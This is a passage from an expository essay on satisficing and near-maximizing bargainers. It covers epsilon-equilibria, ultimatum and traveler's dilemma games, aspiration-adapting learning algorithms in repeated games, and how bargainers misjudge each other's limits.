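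The argument also depends on the best choice being at a flat point, which isn't true of every bargaining problem. Suppose A knows that B's cost of fighting is between 0.1 and 0.12. A then does best to demand 0.1, which B is certain to accept. Demanding less lowers A's payoff by the full difference and prevents no fights. A's expected payoff falls quickly as its demand rises above 0.1, but with a tolerance of 0.005, A might still settle for a demand with up to about a 4% risk of a fight. In cases like this, where a maximizer would already choose the safe option, tolerance can only add risk.

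### Ten owners who must all consent

Suppose ten landowners must all consent to a project and will divide its surplus of 1 among themselves. An equal division would give each of them 0.1. If nine are satisfied with 0.05 each, the tenth can become a *holdout*, a party whose consent is needed and who withholds it to get more. The tenth can demand up to the remaining 0.55, and the project will still go ahead.

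The nine satisficers have made the agreement more secure, but the benefits of their modesty go to the least modest owner, who gets more than all nine together. In the traders' case, two satisficers with equal margins shared the benefits equally on average.

A small tolerance would hardly restrain the tenth owner, because the owner's payoff falls by the full amount of any concession. With a tolerance of 0.005, it would still demand at least 0.545. To be content with 0.05, it would need a tolerance of 0.5, half the value of the project. Low aspirations can prevent a holdout, but only if the owner is willing to accept much less than it could get.

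The project can go ahead with one holdout among the ten owners, but it may fail with two. If the other eight settle for 0.05 each, they leave 0.6, but two holdouts who each demand 0.55, thinking they are alone, want 1.1 in total. Suppose each owner has a 10% chance of being a holdout and otherwise settles for 0.05. If every holdout demands 0.55, the project fails whenever there are two or more, which happens 26% of the time. A maximizing holdout who expects this would ask for less. If every holdout asks for 0.3, there is room for two of them and the project fails only 7% of the time. A holdout can then expect 0.23 on average by asking for 0.3, compared with 0.21 by asking for 0.55, so some of the restraint here comes from maximizing, not satisficing.

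### Radner's epsilon-equilibrium

In the examples so far, the other side's behaviour was given or easy to describe, which made it possible to say what near-maximizers might do. Game theorists have more general definitions for games in which every player only roughly maximizes. In an *epsilon-equilibrium*, or ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy, so each player is a near-maximizer with a tolerance of ε.

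The economist Roy Radner introduced the idea in 1980, in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*. He studied firms that sell the same product for a fixed number of periods. They would all earn more by forming a cartel and restricting output. But in the last period, each firm does best to cheat by selling more, because nobody can punish it afterwards. If everyone will cheat in the last period anyway, no firm has a reason to restrict output in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. So in the standard model, firms that maximize exactly never form a cartel.

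Suppose the price is 1 minus total output, and production costs nothing. Two firms in a cartel earn 0.125 each per period, compared with 0.111 each if they compete. A firm that cheats earns 0.141 in the period when it cheats. If both firms plan to restrict output until one cheats and then compete, the best a firm can do is cheat in the last period. In a market that lasts ten periods, this raises its average profit by only 1.25%. Two firms that ignore gains that small can keep the cartel going to the end. With ten firms, cheating in the last of ten periods raises a firm's average profit by about 20%. The market would have to last about 160 periods to bring this gain down to 1.25%.

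Radner's general results have the same pattern. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, there are ε-equilibria in which the cartel lasts for any length of time. If there are many firms relative to the industry's life, every ε-equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome. A small tolerance can therefore make up for the lack of binding promises if the temptation to break a promise is small compared with everything else the parties earn together. In Fearon's commitment problem, the rising state's temptation was too large to meet this condition.

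But Radner didn't show that tolerant firms will form a cartel, because competing from the first period is also an ε-equilibrium, as is a cartel that collapses halfway through. A cartel agreement benefits all the firms, but their customers pay higher prices.

### An ultimatum with ten dollars at stake

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, such as $10, and the other player, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who knows this should offer the smallest amount possible, say $0.05. But in experiments, proposers often offer $5, and responders often refuse low offers.

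In his book *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, the economist David Levine judges the standard theory by how much money players lose, rather than by how far their behaviour departs from its predictions. He and Drew Fudenberg had calculated that players lose an average of $0.99 per game out of the $10 at stake. Most of this loss falls on proposers who misjudge the chance of a refusal, not on the responders who refuse. By this measure, the players are not very far from maximizing.

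The original paper, *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1997), reports lower average losses, from $0.03 to $0.64 per player over three experiments with stakes of $2 to $30. The difference may come from how Levine and Fudenberg treat players who could not have learned from experience that another choice would pay better. For instance, a proposer who always offers $5 never finds out whether people would accept $4.

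Levine also sees the weakness in this defence and complains that ε-equilibrium "makes too many predictions". With ε = $0.99, there is an ε-equilibrium in which half of the offers are $5 and another in which all of them are $0.05. The small losses implied a narrow range of outcomes in only one of the three experiments.

A responder's tolerance can even create failures where maximizers would have none. Suppose a responder always refuses less than $0.99 and refuses any larger offer of y dollars with probability 0.99/y. Refusing then costs it at most $0.99 on average, however large the offer. A proposer who knows this and wants as much money as possible should offer about $3.15. The responder then refuses 31% of the time, and the proposer expects $4.70. Two exact maximizers would have reached a deal every time, although a very unequal one. The same tolerance would also allow the responder to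 accept every offer.

This example depends on another feature of ε that Levine points out. A player can fall short of the maximum by earning slightly less every time or much less occasionally. A bargainer with a tolerance of 0.005 could concede an extra 0.005 in every negotiation, which would help to secure agreements. It could also lose the same amount on average by refusing, for no reason, a deal worth 0.5 in one of every hundred negotiations, which would not help.

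### Larger tolerances never rule anything out

Every ordinary equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium, because a player who can gain nothing by changing strategy can't gain more than ε. Raising ε can therefore add equilibria but never remove them, so the buyer-seller game always keeps the equilibrium in which the parties never trade. A larger ε can add outcomes in which the parties agree more often, but it can also add ones in which they fail more often, as it did for the traders with harder prices. Raising ε therefore doesn't imply more agreement.

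In *Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Satisficing Goals*, Rajasekaran, Bansal and Vardi (2023) write that agents with many possible payoffs often abandon outcomes that benefit everyone in order to make negligible gains, and all of them end up worse off. They propose giving each agent a threshold to reach instead of a payoff to maximize, so that an agent that has reached its threshold has no reason to abandon the arrangement. They also show that thresholds allow efficient algorithms to find equilibria, and that agents can have several thresholds, which brings them closer to maximizing. But an algorithm that finds an agreement isn't evidence that independent agents would reach it, and the thresholds have to be compatible.

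Tolerance can also lead to agreements with no surplus. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2020), in *Compromise, Don't Optimize*, study players who can't attach probabilities to what they don't know. Such a player works out how far each action could fall short of the best action under any belief it considers possible, then picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Radner's ε is the gain a player needs before it changes strategy, whereas Schlag and Zapechelnyuk derive the shortfall from how uncertain the player is.

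In one of Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's examples, an object is worth the same to the buyer and the seller, but each knows only a range that contains its value. In standard theory, they won't trade, because they will agree on what the object is worth on average. In Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's model, they sometimes do, because each is worried about missing a good deal. But whatever one gains, the other loses, so trading produces no surplus. Counting deals would make this look like an improvement on maximizing, which is a reason to measure surplus instead.

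### Players who accept their second-best reply

*Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2026) measures tolerance by rank instead of money. Each player i has a number kᵢ and is satisfied with any of its kᵢ best replies to what the others are doing. The players are in a *satisficing equilibrium* if all of them are satisfied. When every kᵢ is 1, this is an ordinary equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. When every kᵢ is 2, each player chooses its best or second-best reply.

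Unlike Simon's players, these have no aspiration level, and an option that ranks second may fall to fifth if better ones appear. Pradelski and Tarbush favor ranks because people's choices show which options they prefer, but often not by how much. A player may choose a lower-ranked option because it had no time to examine them all, or because it wrongly believes it is choosing the best. Pradelski and Tarbush also cite the economist Amartya Sen's point that somebody may take the second-best option to avoid looking greedy, a familiar motive when people divide a cake.

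Their version of the Traveler's Dilemma shows how such players can do better than maximizers. Two players each ask for a whole number of dollars between 2 and 11. If they ask for the same amount, both get it. Otherwise, the player who asked for less gets that lower amount plus $2, and the other gets the lower amount minus $2. If both ask for $11, either could gain $1 by asking for $10 instead. The same is true of every amount above $2, so the only equilibrium for maximizers is to ask for $2 each. For players who are content with their second-best reply, asking for $11 each is also an equilibrium. In experiments, people do tend to ask for large amounts.

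But so is asking for any other equal amount, including $2, and so are a few unequal outcomes. In one, a player asks for $4 and gets nothing, while the other asks for $2. Pradelski and Tarbush say they would need a separate theory of selection to predict what people do.

Accepting the second-best reply isn't always a small sacrifice either. In a game devised by the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, each player asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and gets that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The best reply to a player who asks for 20 is to ask for 19, which yields 39. The second-best reply is to ask for 20 as well, which yields 19 shekels less. Two players who are content with second best can settle on 20 each, but this requires a large tolerance in money. If no player randomizes, the game has no ε-equilibrium until ε reaches 8. In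 the first ones to appear, players ask for low amounts, whereas participants in the experiment tended to ask for high ones.

Ranks have a further drawback in bargaining, because what a given k allows depends on how many options there are. If two players divide $1 in whole cents, the second-best demand is usually one cent below the best, so a player content with second best concedes almost nothing. But a responder in the ultimatum game has only two options, to accept or to refuse. If it is content with second best, it is content to refuse $5 out of $10, or even $9, which would leave both players with nothing.

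Pradelski and Tarbush's main results are about whether equilibria exist in games where players can't randomize and each player's ranking of its options is drawn at random. When there are many players and all of them maximize, about 63% of these games have an equilibrium. If one particular player will also accept its second-best reply, the figure is about 86%. If that player can be chosen separately for each game, nearly all games have an equilibrium, and the exceptions become rapidly rarer as the number of players grows.

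An equilibrium in this sense is an outcome that no player wants to leave unilaterally. It may be a deal or a deadlock, so this result doesn't prove that a little tolerance makes agreement almost certain. Random games also have little in common with negotiations, where everyone's gains depend on reaching one of a limited set of deals, and results for large numbers of players don't carry over directly to two.

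The proofs also show that the expected number of satisficing equilibria in a random game is the product of the players' k values. For ten players, it is 1 if they are all maximizers and 1,024 if they are all content with second best. Pradelski and Tarbush can still call their predictions sharp, because ten players with ten options each have ten billion possible combinations. Such predictions are useful for testing the theory, but much less useful to ten landowners who want to know whether they will end up with one of the good combinations.

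Pradelski and Tarbush accept that the additional equilibria may be better or worse for the players than the ones maximizers would reach. They also describe a simple process in which players revise their choices at random times, each picking one of their k best replies to what the others last did. If every player's k is at least 2, this process eventually settles on a satisficing equilibrium in nearly all games with many players and a bounded number of options, though it isn't designed to find a good one. No suitable data yet exist on how large k is for real people or whether it falls as they become more sophisticated.

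A designer of learning agents may be able to influence which equilibrium the agents reach. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) covers agents that keep their strategy when they are satisfied with it and look for another when they aren't. If being within ε of its best reply is enough to satisfy an agent, the learning process can stop in more places, and the designer could try to guide it to a different one. For the state in Fearon's model, that would mean learning to choose the demand with a 22% risk of war over the one with a 53% risk, although both are worth the same to it.

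## Do satisficers that learn from experience settle on efficient agreements?

A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level may set it too high or too low, and a near-maximizer has to work out its best attainable payoff before it can settle for a little less. An agent that learns from experience what to aspire to could avoid both problems. It doesn't need to know the other side's interests, or even that there is another side. Since the 1990s, economists and computer scientists have studied simple rules of this kind in games that the same players repeat many times. They mainly ask whether the players end up at an *efficient* outcome, one where no party can do better without another doing worse. Pairs of players often do, but the results depend on how high the aspirations start, how fast they move and how many players have to be satisfied at once.

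### A moving aspiration level

Most of these rules are variants of the one in Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*. After each round, a player compares its payoff with its aspiration level. If the payoff is at least as high, the player repeats its action. If the payoff is lower, the player switches to another action with a probability that depends on the shortfall. It then moves its aspiration towards the payoff it has just received:

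new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × latest payoff,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.99, the aspiration covers 1% of the distance each round.

Karandikar and colleagues studied the rule in the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two maximizers who play once will both defect and get 1 each.

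Suppose two satisficers start with aspirations of 5 and λ = 0.99, and a dissatisfied player tosses a coin to choose its next move. At first, no outcome satisfies both. Mutual cooperation pays less than either wants, and a player who exploits the other is satisfied only until the other starts defecting too. They move among the outcomes at random and earn about 2 per round on average, so their aspirations fall towards 2. After roughly 110 rounds, the aspirations drop below 3, and mutual cooperation becomes the only outcome that satisfies both. The players then reach it by chance, within ten rounds on average, and keep repeating it. Mutual defection would satisfy them only if both aspirations fell to 1, and even a player who got nothing in every round would need about another 110 rounds to fall that far.

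The players reach the efficient outcome because their aspirations start high and fall slowly. If both had started with aspirations of 0.5 and happened to defect in the first round, they would have been satisfied with 1 each and kept defecting. If λ had been 0.5, two rounds of getting nothing would have lowered a player's aspiration from 2.5 to about 0.6, low enough to accept mutual defection.

Dividing a pie works in a similar way. Suppose Ann aspires to 0.9 of the pie and Bill to 0.8, so the bargaining slack is −0.7. Until they agree, they get nothing, and each aspiration shrinks by a fixed percentage per round. When their aspirations add up to exactly one pie, the slack is zero, and a deal can satisfy both without wasting anything. If both aspirations shrink by 1% per round, Ann gets 0.53 and Bill 0.47 in that deal. If Bill's shrinks by 2% per round instead, Ann gets 0.62 and Bill 0.38,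 so the difference between their speeds affects who gets more. Speed also affects how much they waste, because their aspirations keep falling if they take too long to find a deal once the slack is positive, and they may then settle for demands that leave part of the pie unclaimed.

### What the proofs require

Karandikar and colleagues added occasional random changes, which they called trembles, to the players' aspirations. They proved that if aspirations move slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run. They also covered games of coordination and common interest, in which the players' interests conflict less.

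In the example, a single tremble can end mutual defection, whereas cooperation usually recovers from one. Suppose both players have settled on mutual defection, with aspirations of 1, and one player's aspiration jumps to 1.5. That player becomes dissatisfied and eventually tries cooperating. The other gets 5 for a round, which raises its aspiration slightly above 1, so mutual defection no longer satisfies either of them. They search again and soon find mutual cooperation. Now suppose they have settled on mutual cooperation and one player's aspiration jumps from 3 to 3.5. Cooperation breaks down for about 70 rounds, until that aspiration is back below 3. The other player's aspiration is still well above 1 at that point, so they return to cooperating.

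However, "in the long run" can mean a very long time. If each player's aspiration trembles once in 1,000 rounds, and half of the trembles are upward, a pair stuck in mutual defection waits about 1,000 rounds for an upward tremble to free them, and few real negotiators meet that often.

*Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games* (Pazgal, 1998) proves that satisficers almost always reach the best outcome in games where one outcome is best for everyone. The proof also requires high enough initial aspirations and assumptions about the trembles, although Pazgal's simulations suggest that the exact form of the trembles matters little. These games are a weaker test for bargaining because the players have nothing to divide and only need to avoid settling for an outcome that is worse for everyone.

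Other versions of the rule give less encouraging results. *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001) studies players who keep their aspirations fixed for many plays at a time and adjust them between these long rounds according to the average payoff. If such players settle on a fixed pair of actions, it is either efficient or a *protected* equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its action alone or be hurt if the other changes. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is protected, and the players can end up there from a substantial range of initial aspirations. *Essays in Economic Theory* (Yi, 2014) uses a rule in which players also keep a running estimate of what their current action is worth. These players reach efficient outcomes in coordination games, but in the prisoner's dilemma they end up in permanent cooperation or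 permanent defection, depending on how they have played in the past.

Whether the players stay together also matters. Palomino and Vega-Redondo (1999), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, found only partial cooperation in a large population where everyone got a new partner each period and shared an aspiration level based on how the whole population was doing. A pair that stays together can find mutual cooperation and keep it, but in this population a cooperator who has just done well may meet a defector next and become dissatisfied. Lim and Wittek (2018), in *Satisfied-Defect, Unsatisfied-Cooperate*, note that in evolutionary models of the prisoner's dilemma, players who switch when dissatisfied usually cooperate less often than they defect, much like players who imitate whoever is doing well. The optimistic theorems are therefore better evidence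 about lasting relationships than about dealings between strangers.

### More options and more players

A negotiation usually offers more than two options and may involve more than two parties. The computer scientists Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extended the rule to a game with any number of either. Each of N agents has M units of a resource and decides how many of them, u, to give to a group goal. It spends the rest on itself. Its payoff is

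(average contribution − k × u) / (M × (1 − k)),

where k lies between 1/N and 1 and measures how tempting it is to keep the resource. If everyone gives everything, each agent gets 1. If nobody gives anything, each gets 0. With two agents, M = 10 and k = 0.6, each unit an agent gives costs it 0.025 and brings the other 0.125. An agent that keeps everything while the other gives everything gets 1.25, and the other gets −0.25. Giving nothing is always the best reply, as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma.

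Stimpson and Goodrich's agents don't know the payoff formula or what the other agents do. A dissatisfied agent picks its next contribution at random from all M + 1 possibilities. In simulations with two agents, both started with aspirations between 1.5 and 2, higher than any payoff they could get, and ended with average payoffs close to the maximum of 1. Adding more possible contributions lowered the average only moderately, mainly because the agents sometimes settled on contributions slightly below the full amount.

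Adding agents lowered payoffs much more. With ten agents and a moderate number of options, the average payoff approached 0.5, hardly better than if the agents had chosen their contributions at random and so given half of their resources on average. One reason is that random search rarely finds full cooperation in a large group. If ten agents each choose at random between two options, they all contribute fully in about one round in 1,000. With four options each, this happens in about one round in a million. Their aspirations will usually have fallen long before then, to levels at which worse outcomes satisfy everyone. Raising λ gives the agents more time to search, but they also take longer to settle.

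Agents that tried to maximize did worse. Stimpson and Goodrich compared the satisficers with *Q-learners*, which estimate from experience how much each action pays and increasingly choose the one that seems best. The Q-learners usually ended up giving nothing, and only occasionally learned to cooperate. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008), a later paper on the same game, reports cooperation rates for Q-learners of 40% with two agents, 35% with three and 20% with ten. Letting them remember what everyone did in the previous round made no significant difference. These were simple learners, so their failure doesn't show that every maximizer would fail. A maximizer that understood how its actions affect the other agents' later behaviour could have good reason to cooperate.

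A satisficer that cooperates with its own kind could be an easy victim for others. Stimpson and Goodrich therefore worked out what happens when every other agent always gives nothing. The satisficer then gets 0 if it also gives nothing and loses more the more it gives. Its aspiration falls, and once it drops below 0, there is a period in which giving nothing is the only action that satisfies it. If it tries this action during that period, it sticks with it. Otherwise its aspiration may fall far enough to accept giving one unit for ever. The length of the period, T, is at least

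log((M − 1)/M) / log λ − 1 rounds,

and the probability of finding the right action in time is at least 1 − (M/(M + 1))^T. With M = 10 and λ = 0.99, this guarantees only about nine rounds and a 59% chance of success. With λ = 0.999, it guarantees about 104 rounds and a chance above 99.9%. Missing the period also costs little, because the agent will probably settle on a small contribution. An opponent that sets out to exploit the rule, and sometimes cooperates to keep the satisficer's aspiration up, is more dangerous than one that always defects.

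Stimpson and Goodrich report that, by a similar proof, satisficers playing one another will probably all contribute fully if λ is suitable and their initial aspirations are high and similar. The similarity requirement matters. When Crandall and Goodrich had each agent estimate its highest possible payoff during a trial period, and the trial periods differed in length, the average payoff in a game with three agents and three options was only about 0.85.

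### When high aspirations miss the efficient outcome

Crandall and Goodrich named this rule the S-algorithm and applied it to games in general. They proved that every two-player game with a finite number of actions has a range of aspirations in which at least one outcome satisfies both players, every such outcome is efficient or very nearly so, and the players have some chance of finding one. If the players' aspirations move slowly enough, they will probably find such an outcome before leaving the range.

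The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players' aspirations will ever enter the range. In one of Crandall and Goodrich's games, the row player chooses A or B and the column player chooses a or b, with these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88, 50 | 88, 25 |
| B | 25, 100 | 100, 75 |

The players do well if they choose B and b, which pays the row player 100 and the column player 75. But A pays the row player 88 whatever the column player does. Suppose both start with aspirations of 100, and the row player's aspiration falls to 88 before the column player's falls to 75. If the row player then tries A, it is satisfied and stops searching for good, so the column player can get no more than 50. Both players would have done better if the column player had started with a lower aspiration. High initial aspirations are a good rule of thumb, but the order in which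 the players become satisfied can matter more.

Starting with high aspirations also worked well in most of the other games Crandall and Goodrich tried. One was a *stag hunt*, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 100, playing safe together gives each 50, and a player who cooperates alone loses 125. The satisficers learned to cooperate. Q-learners and two other standard types of learner played safe, presumably because cooperation had usually gone badly while they were still experimenting. Crandall and Goodrich also generated 50 random two-player games with five actions each. Satisficers whose aspirations started at their highest possible payoff earned only slightly less than they would have under the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without agreement. They settled within about 100 rounds in every game, while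 the other learners were still changing their behaviour after 15,000.

The S-algorithm can't learn to take turns, because a satisfied player always repeats the same action. In one game, players who alternate between winning 100 and getting nothing would average 50 each. The satisficers never settled into a stable pattern and averaged about 33. Q-learners averaged 50, but they did so by exploiting each other for long stretches. This is a serious limitation of the S-algorithm in bargaining, where taking turns is an obvious way to share something that can't be divided.

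Crandall and Goodrich's improved version, SALT, learns from experience which aspiration levels are worth jumping to, so it depends much less on where it starts. In the game above, row players learned to aim for 100 and column players for about 75, which is the efficient outcome. SALT also provably limits how much any opponent can exploit it, given certain assumptions about its settings. However, it takes longer to learn than the S-algorithm, and with some settings its payoffs still fell sharply as players were added to the contribution game. Another of their algorithms, M-Qubed, applies similar ideas but also learns the payoffs and keeps track of past actions, so it can learn coordinated solutions in games like the turn-taking one. It needs to see what the other players do.

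### Efficient agreement without a settled division

Unlike players in the prisoner's dilemma, for whom mutual cooperation is an obvious target, bargainers who divide a surplus have many efficient outcomes to choose from and disagree about which is best. In *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, Napel (2002) studied satisficers in the simplest game with this feature. A proposer can make an equal offer, which gives both players 2, or a low offer, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1. The responder always accepts an equal offer but can refuse a low one, which leaves both with nothing. Standard theory predicts the unequal division, for the same reason as in the full ultimatum game.

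Napel's players follow Karandikar and colleagues' rule, including the trembles. Each player knows the range of its own possible payoffs but observes only its own action and payoff, and needn't realize that it is playing against anyone. Napel had in mind the small, habitual negotiations between flatmates, spouses or coworkers over who does which chores or what film to watch.

His first theorem is that the share of rounds ending in disagreement goes to zero as trembles become very rare and aspirations move very slowly. Suppose the players are stuck with low offers and refusals, and both have come to expect nothing. If the responder's aspiration trembles upward, the responder will become dissatisfied and start accepting. The responder then gets 1 and the proposer 3, which satisfies both. To get stuck again, they would have to disagree for so long that both aspirations fell almost to zero. If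 aspirations move slowly, one player will almost certainly give way before that happens.

Napel's second theorem is that this process doesn't favour any particular division. Depending on how widely aspirations tremble, the players may spend almost all their time at 2–2, almost all of it at 3–1, or much of it at each. For example, if large trembles happen only when the players are dividing equally, they will eventually move to 3–1 and stay there. If aspirations can tremble to any possible level under either division, both divisions keep recurring.

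The theorems describe a limit that no real players reach, so Napel also simulated less extreme players. Their aspirations moved 20% of the way to the latest payoff each round and trembled once in 20 rounds on average. Even a very dissatisfied player repeated its action at least 70% of the time. Over 20 million rounds, he found the following:

| Outcome | Proposer's payoff | Responder's payoff | Share of rounds |
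|---|---|---|---|
| Equal offer, responder prepared to refuse a low one | 2 | 2 | 43.3% |
| Equal offer, responder prepared to accept a low one | 2 | 2 | 18.5% |
| Low offer, accepted | 3 | 1 | 36.7% |
| Low offer, refused | 0 | 0 | 1.5% |

On average, the proposer gets about 2.34 and the responder 1.60, so together they lose only about 1.5% of the available surplus. They typically stay with one division for a long time, until a tremble causes a dispute, after which they sometimes switch to the other division.

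During a dispute, the proposer wants more than 2 and the responder wants more than 1. Their aspirations may add up to less than the surplus of 4, but the game allows only two divisions, and neither satisfies both players. Whoever gives way first will probably get the worse division. Napel found that a player earns more on average if it is more reluctant to change its action when very dissatisfied, or if its aspiration moves more slowly. If both players are reluctant to change their actions, they disagree more often and their combined payoff falls. Stubbornness also helps in Abreu and Gul's model, where a bargainer gains by appearing unable to concede. In Napel's simulations, it helps even though neither player forms beliefs about the other.

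A player also earns more if its aspiration trembles more often or more widely. An upward tremble can start a dispute that the player may win, while the other player doesn't notice a downward tremble and so can't take advantage of it. A player also does better if it reacts strongly to small disappointments but is stubborn about large ones. All these findings come from changing one characteristic at a time around a single set of values, so they may not hold for very different players.

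Napel's low rate of disagreement is partly due to the game's simplicity. The proposer has two possible offers, and one of them always leads to agreement. With finer divisions, the players would have to find a matching pair of actions among many, as in Stimpson and Goodrich's game.

### Haggling over hypotheses

The learners so far have no theory of why an action pays well or badly. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024), a post from a research programme on the mathematics of learning agents, proposes a more sophisticated agent that might arrive at similar behaviour. It starts with a finite set of hypotheses about how the other players behave. In each step, the agent

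1. discards every hypothesis that its experience has contradicted,
2. finds the remaining hypotheses that promise it the highest payoff,
3. picks one of them at random, favouring those it considered more likely at the start, and
4. follows the best plan under that hypothesis until something contradicts it.

"Infra-Bayesian" refers to a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified. The agent then counts only on the worst-case payoff the hypothesis allows. This matters when agents of similar complexity meet, because an agent can't contain a complete model of every opponent as complicated as itself.

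Such an agent maximizes under each hypothesis, but it stops searching once it gets the reward its current hypothesis predicted, so that prediction works much like an aspiration level. It starts high and falls as experience rules out the more optimistic hypotheses. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents begin by defecting, since the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward is that the other will keep cooperating anyway. When this fails, they try hypotheses under which they can exploit the other most of the time, then less often. If they lower their demands at similar rates, they may reach mutual cooperation. An agent with fewer optimistic hypotheses lowers its demands faster and may settle for a deal in which the other sometimes defects against it. Ann and Bill's shares of the pie likewise depended on how fast each lowered their demands.

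The agents must also find each other's terms for cooperation at the right time. The post describes hypotheses that work like passwords: if the agent plays a certain sequence of moves, the other will then cooperate for as long as the agent does. Two agents can establish lasting cooperation if they happen to finish their passwords at the same time. They can also agree on a repeating pattern of actions. For example, two friends who prefer different pubs, but would rather go to either together than drink alone, could learn to alternate. The S-algorithm can't learn to do this. If the agents consider simple hypotheses more likely, they are also more likely to end up with simple arrangements, which might help determine the division that Napel's theorem leaves open.

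The post proves a guarantee for a single agent. If one of the agent's hypotheses is true, the agent will in the long run earn at least what that hypothesis promises, provided it gives enough weight to the future. A second result extends this to an infinite class of hypotheses by letting the agent consider more of them the more it values the future. Both results assume that no action has irreversible consequences. An opponent who never forgives a defection would violate this assumption, because the agent could permanently lose the opponent's cooperation while testing its first, greedy hypothesis.

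The post offers only conjectures about where two or more of these agents will end up. One is that if a single outcome is best for everyone, they will almost certainly find it, given enough suitable passwords. The other, for two-player games in general, is that they will end up either close to an efficient outcome or in a fallback, where one agent plays whatever guarantees it the most and the other responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fallback is mutual defection. The researcher who guided the work wrote in a review that the argument is quite informal and lacks even a rigorous conjecture. She also noted that it resembles aspiration-based learning, citing Crandall and Goodrich.

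According to the post, we shouldn't expect efficient agreements in general when there are three or more players. In one of its examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie lower their demands at similar rates until Alice and Bob can meet theirs without Charlie. Alice and Bob stop there, although another outcome would have been better for at least one of the three and worse for none. Stimpson and Goodrich's agents did badly in large groups for a different reason: they rarely found an outcome that satisfied everyone before their aspirations fell. Here, Alice and Bob settle on an outcome that satisfies them both before Charlie can influence it.

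## Do satisficers misjudge each other's limits or settle too early?

Satisficers that play hundreds of rounds together can reach an efficient outcome without knowing anything about each other. Bargainers who meet only once or a few times have to guess what the other side will accept, mostly from the offers it makes and refuses. This is hard with satisficers because their refusals depend on their aspiration levels, which may be far from their reservation values, and their acceptances often end the talks before anyone has learned much. Maximizers also hide information by bluffing, but a maximizer will drop the bluff if convinced it would otherwise lose the deal.

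### A refusal at 90

Suppose a seller is content with any price that covers the 70 her object cost her. A buyer would gain by paying anything up to 100, but he considers 80 a good price and holds out for it. She makes a final offer of 90, and he refuses.

The seller knows that half of her customers value the object at 100 and the other half at 60. A maximizer who valued it at 100 would accept a final offer of 90, because a gain of 10 is better than nothing. When this buyer refuses 90, she concludes that the buyer values it at 60 and that no deal is possible, so she ends the talks. They lose a surplus of 30, although any price between 70 and 80 would have satisfied both of them.

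She has mistaken an aspiration level for a reservation value. If a maximizer believes an offer is final, its answer shows whether its reservation value is above or below the price, whereas a satisficer's answer shows only whether the price meets its aspiration.

Suppose she learns that 40% of the customers who value the object at 100 refuse to pay more than 80. Out of every 100 customers, 70 will refuse 90, and 20 of those would pay 80. After a refusal, a second offer of 80 therefore earns her about 2.9 on average. But if she regularly lowers her price, the 30 maximizers who would have paid 90 will also wait for 80. She will then earn 500 by selling to 50 customers at a profit of 10 each, instead of 600 by selling to 30 customers at a profit of 20 each, so she may choose to lose the satisficers even though she understands them.

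She could also make the opposite mistake. A buyer whose reservation value really is 80 would refuse 90 too. If she thinks he is only holding out for a better price, she may wait for him to concede or threaten to leave, even though he would have accepted an offer of 75. He can tell her that 80 is his limit, but a buyer who would pay 100 can say the same, just as flexible bargainers can imitate obstinate ones in Abreu and Gul's model.

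Public announcements aren't reliable either. In *Aspiration and Bargaining* (2026), Khan and a co-author model leaders whose reputations depend on how well they do compared with their public aspirations. Leaders who choose their own aspirations don't choose a pair that both will attain. If neither randomizes, one of them aims low, and if they do randomize, one may aim too high.

People often use the other side's first offer to guess its limit. They start from that number but often adjust too little, according to the negotiation study *Winning a battle but losing the war*. They can also misjudge their own limits. Schaerer, Loschelder and Swaab (2016), in *Bargaining zone distortion in negotiations*, found that negotiators with several alternatives to a deal gave lower estimates of both sides' reservation prices and made lower demands than negotiators with only one.

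An aspiration can also distort a bargainer's view of its own reservation value. Schneider (2004), in *Aspirations in Negotiation*, describes law professor Russell Korobkin's argument that high aspirations lead negotiators to set their bottom lines too high, especially when the right bottom line is hard to work out. If the buyer comes to believe that he can't afford more than 80, he will refuse 90 even after he has given up hope of a low price. Schelling's house buyer deliberately imposed a similar limit on himself.

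### What a quick acceptance leaves unknown

If the seller had opened at 78, the buyer would have accepted at once. A quick deal wastes nothing when they are negotiating only over price, because any deal between 70 and 100 produces the same surplus of 30. But the buyer would know only that her cost is at most 78, and the seller would know only that he will pay at least 78, so neither would know how much more the other could have conceded.

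Richard Larrick and George Wu studied how well people judge the size of the bargaining zone in *Claiming a large slice of a small pie* (2007). In three studies, each with 156 to 266 business students, the students played buyers for a motorcycle manufacturer and sellers from a parts supplier who had 45 minutes to agree on a price, as Medical Xpress reported in *Most People Don't Bargain as Well as They Think They Do* (2007). In the first two studies, they varied either the size of the bargaining zone or what each side expected the other's limit to be. In the third, they paid students for accurate estimates of the other side's limit.

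In all three studies, the students thought the bargaining zone was smaller than it was. They believed they had won between 56% and 72% of the surplus on average. The true average was 50%, as it must be when two people divide the whole surplus.

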